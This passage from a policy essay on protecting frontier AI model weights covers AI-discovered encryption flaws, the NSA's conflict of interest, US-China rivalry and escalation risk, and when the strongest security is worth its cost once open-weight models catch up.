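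A pause could still help for a few months. Each new finding at a company with poor security gives spies more to steal, and they could use a stolen attack long before others had replaced the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer methods, based on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027, but many banks and hospitals will probably take longer. However, a pause also delays learning which systems most need replacing, and it wouldn't stop a Chinese laboratory from doing its own research. Better security at the companies would reduce the danger of theft without that delay.

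The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so an unpublished weakness could be useful to it. If a small team coordinated all further research with the agency, the NSA would learn of new attacks early. No public evidence shows that this was its motive, but the conflict is a reason to let independent cryptographers with clearances review such requests and to make each request expire after a fixed time.

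The secrecy already has drawbacks for the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the companies did not name the affected methods. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice, while in another statement it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the danger is serious but not imminent. Even so, a bank has little information for deciding which systems to replace first.

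### Rivalry with China

American developers often justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China, but Harjas objects that a lead is worth little if China can steal it. By this reasoning, better security makes the rivalry safer. A developer with a secure lead of several months could spend some of that time testing a dangerous model before training the next. Without good security, a delay might only give a foreign service more time to steal the model and catch up.

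Harjas goes further, arguing that the United States should not let its developers build more advanced models until they can withstand attacks by states. The United States would find this hard to do alone. If reaching SL5 takes five years and Chinese developers are seven to ten months behind, the range The Cipher Brief cites, they could overtake the Americans early in the pause. China would have to stop as well, and each side would need some way to check that the other had stopped.

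Tight security can also make a rival more suspicious. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it had only a few, but by then the fear had helped to justify a large American build-up. If frontier research moved to closed government sites, Chinese officials would have to guess how advanced it was and might assume the worst. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned that an American crash programme to build superintelligence could provoke hostile countermeasures, including sabotage.

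Comparisons with the atomic bomb may add to this danger. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that the Manhattan Project had no paying customers, whereas AI developers serve millions of people. A government that moved frontier AI to secret sites would have to give up much of that business or keep copies of the models outside.

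The best answer to fears of escalation is to protect the weights while being open about what the models can do. From the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged detailed data on their missiles under arms treaties but kept their warhead designs secret. A developer could similarly publish test results and safety incidents without revealing its methods. It could not publish everything, because some results would show rivals which abilities to aim for. Ordinary protection of weights seems more likely to calm the rivalry than to intensify it, but a secret government programme could easily intensify it. There is little evidence for either prediction, because no country has yet tried to protect frontier AI at this level.

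### If open models soon catch up

Guarding weights can look pointless when a thief who is willing to wait a few months can download a similar model for free. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, and many Chinese developers publish their weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. One example is access to the chips that run the models.

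But a lag of seven months can matter a great deal. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, its developer can use it to help other companies fix them before criminals have a comparable model. A foreign intelligence service that stole the model on the first day could exploit the same flaws before they were fixed. The average lag could also change. Beijing may limit access to China's best models, and if American companies made distillation and theft harder, their rivals might take longer to catch up.

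The objection is more convincing for older models. Paying for SL5 protection makes little sense when a model's weights are no better than those anyone can download for free, unless they would also reveal valuable design secrets. The AI Diffusion rule used this reasoning to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

A developer could therefore limit its most expensive protection to its newest models. Suppose it uses each model internally for three months before release, and an open-weight equivalent appears seven months after release. Each model would then need the strongest protection for about ten months. A developer that finished a new model every four months would always have two or three models at this stage, so it would need its most secure facilities permanently. But it could move each model to cheaper facilities once open-weight models caught up.
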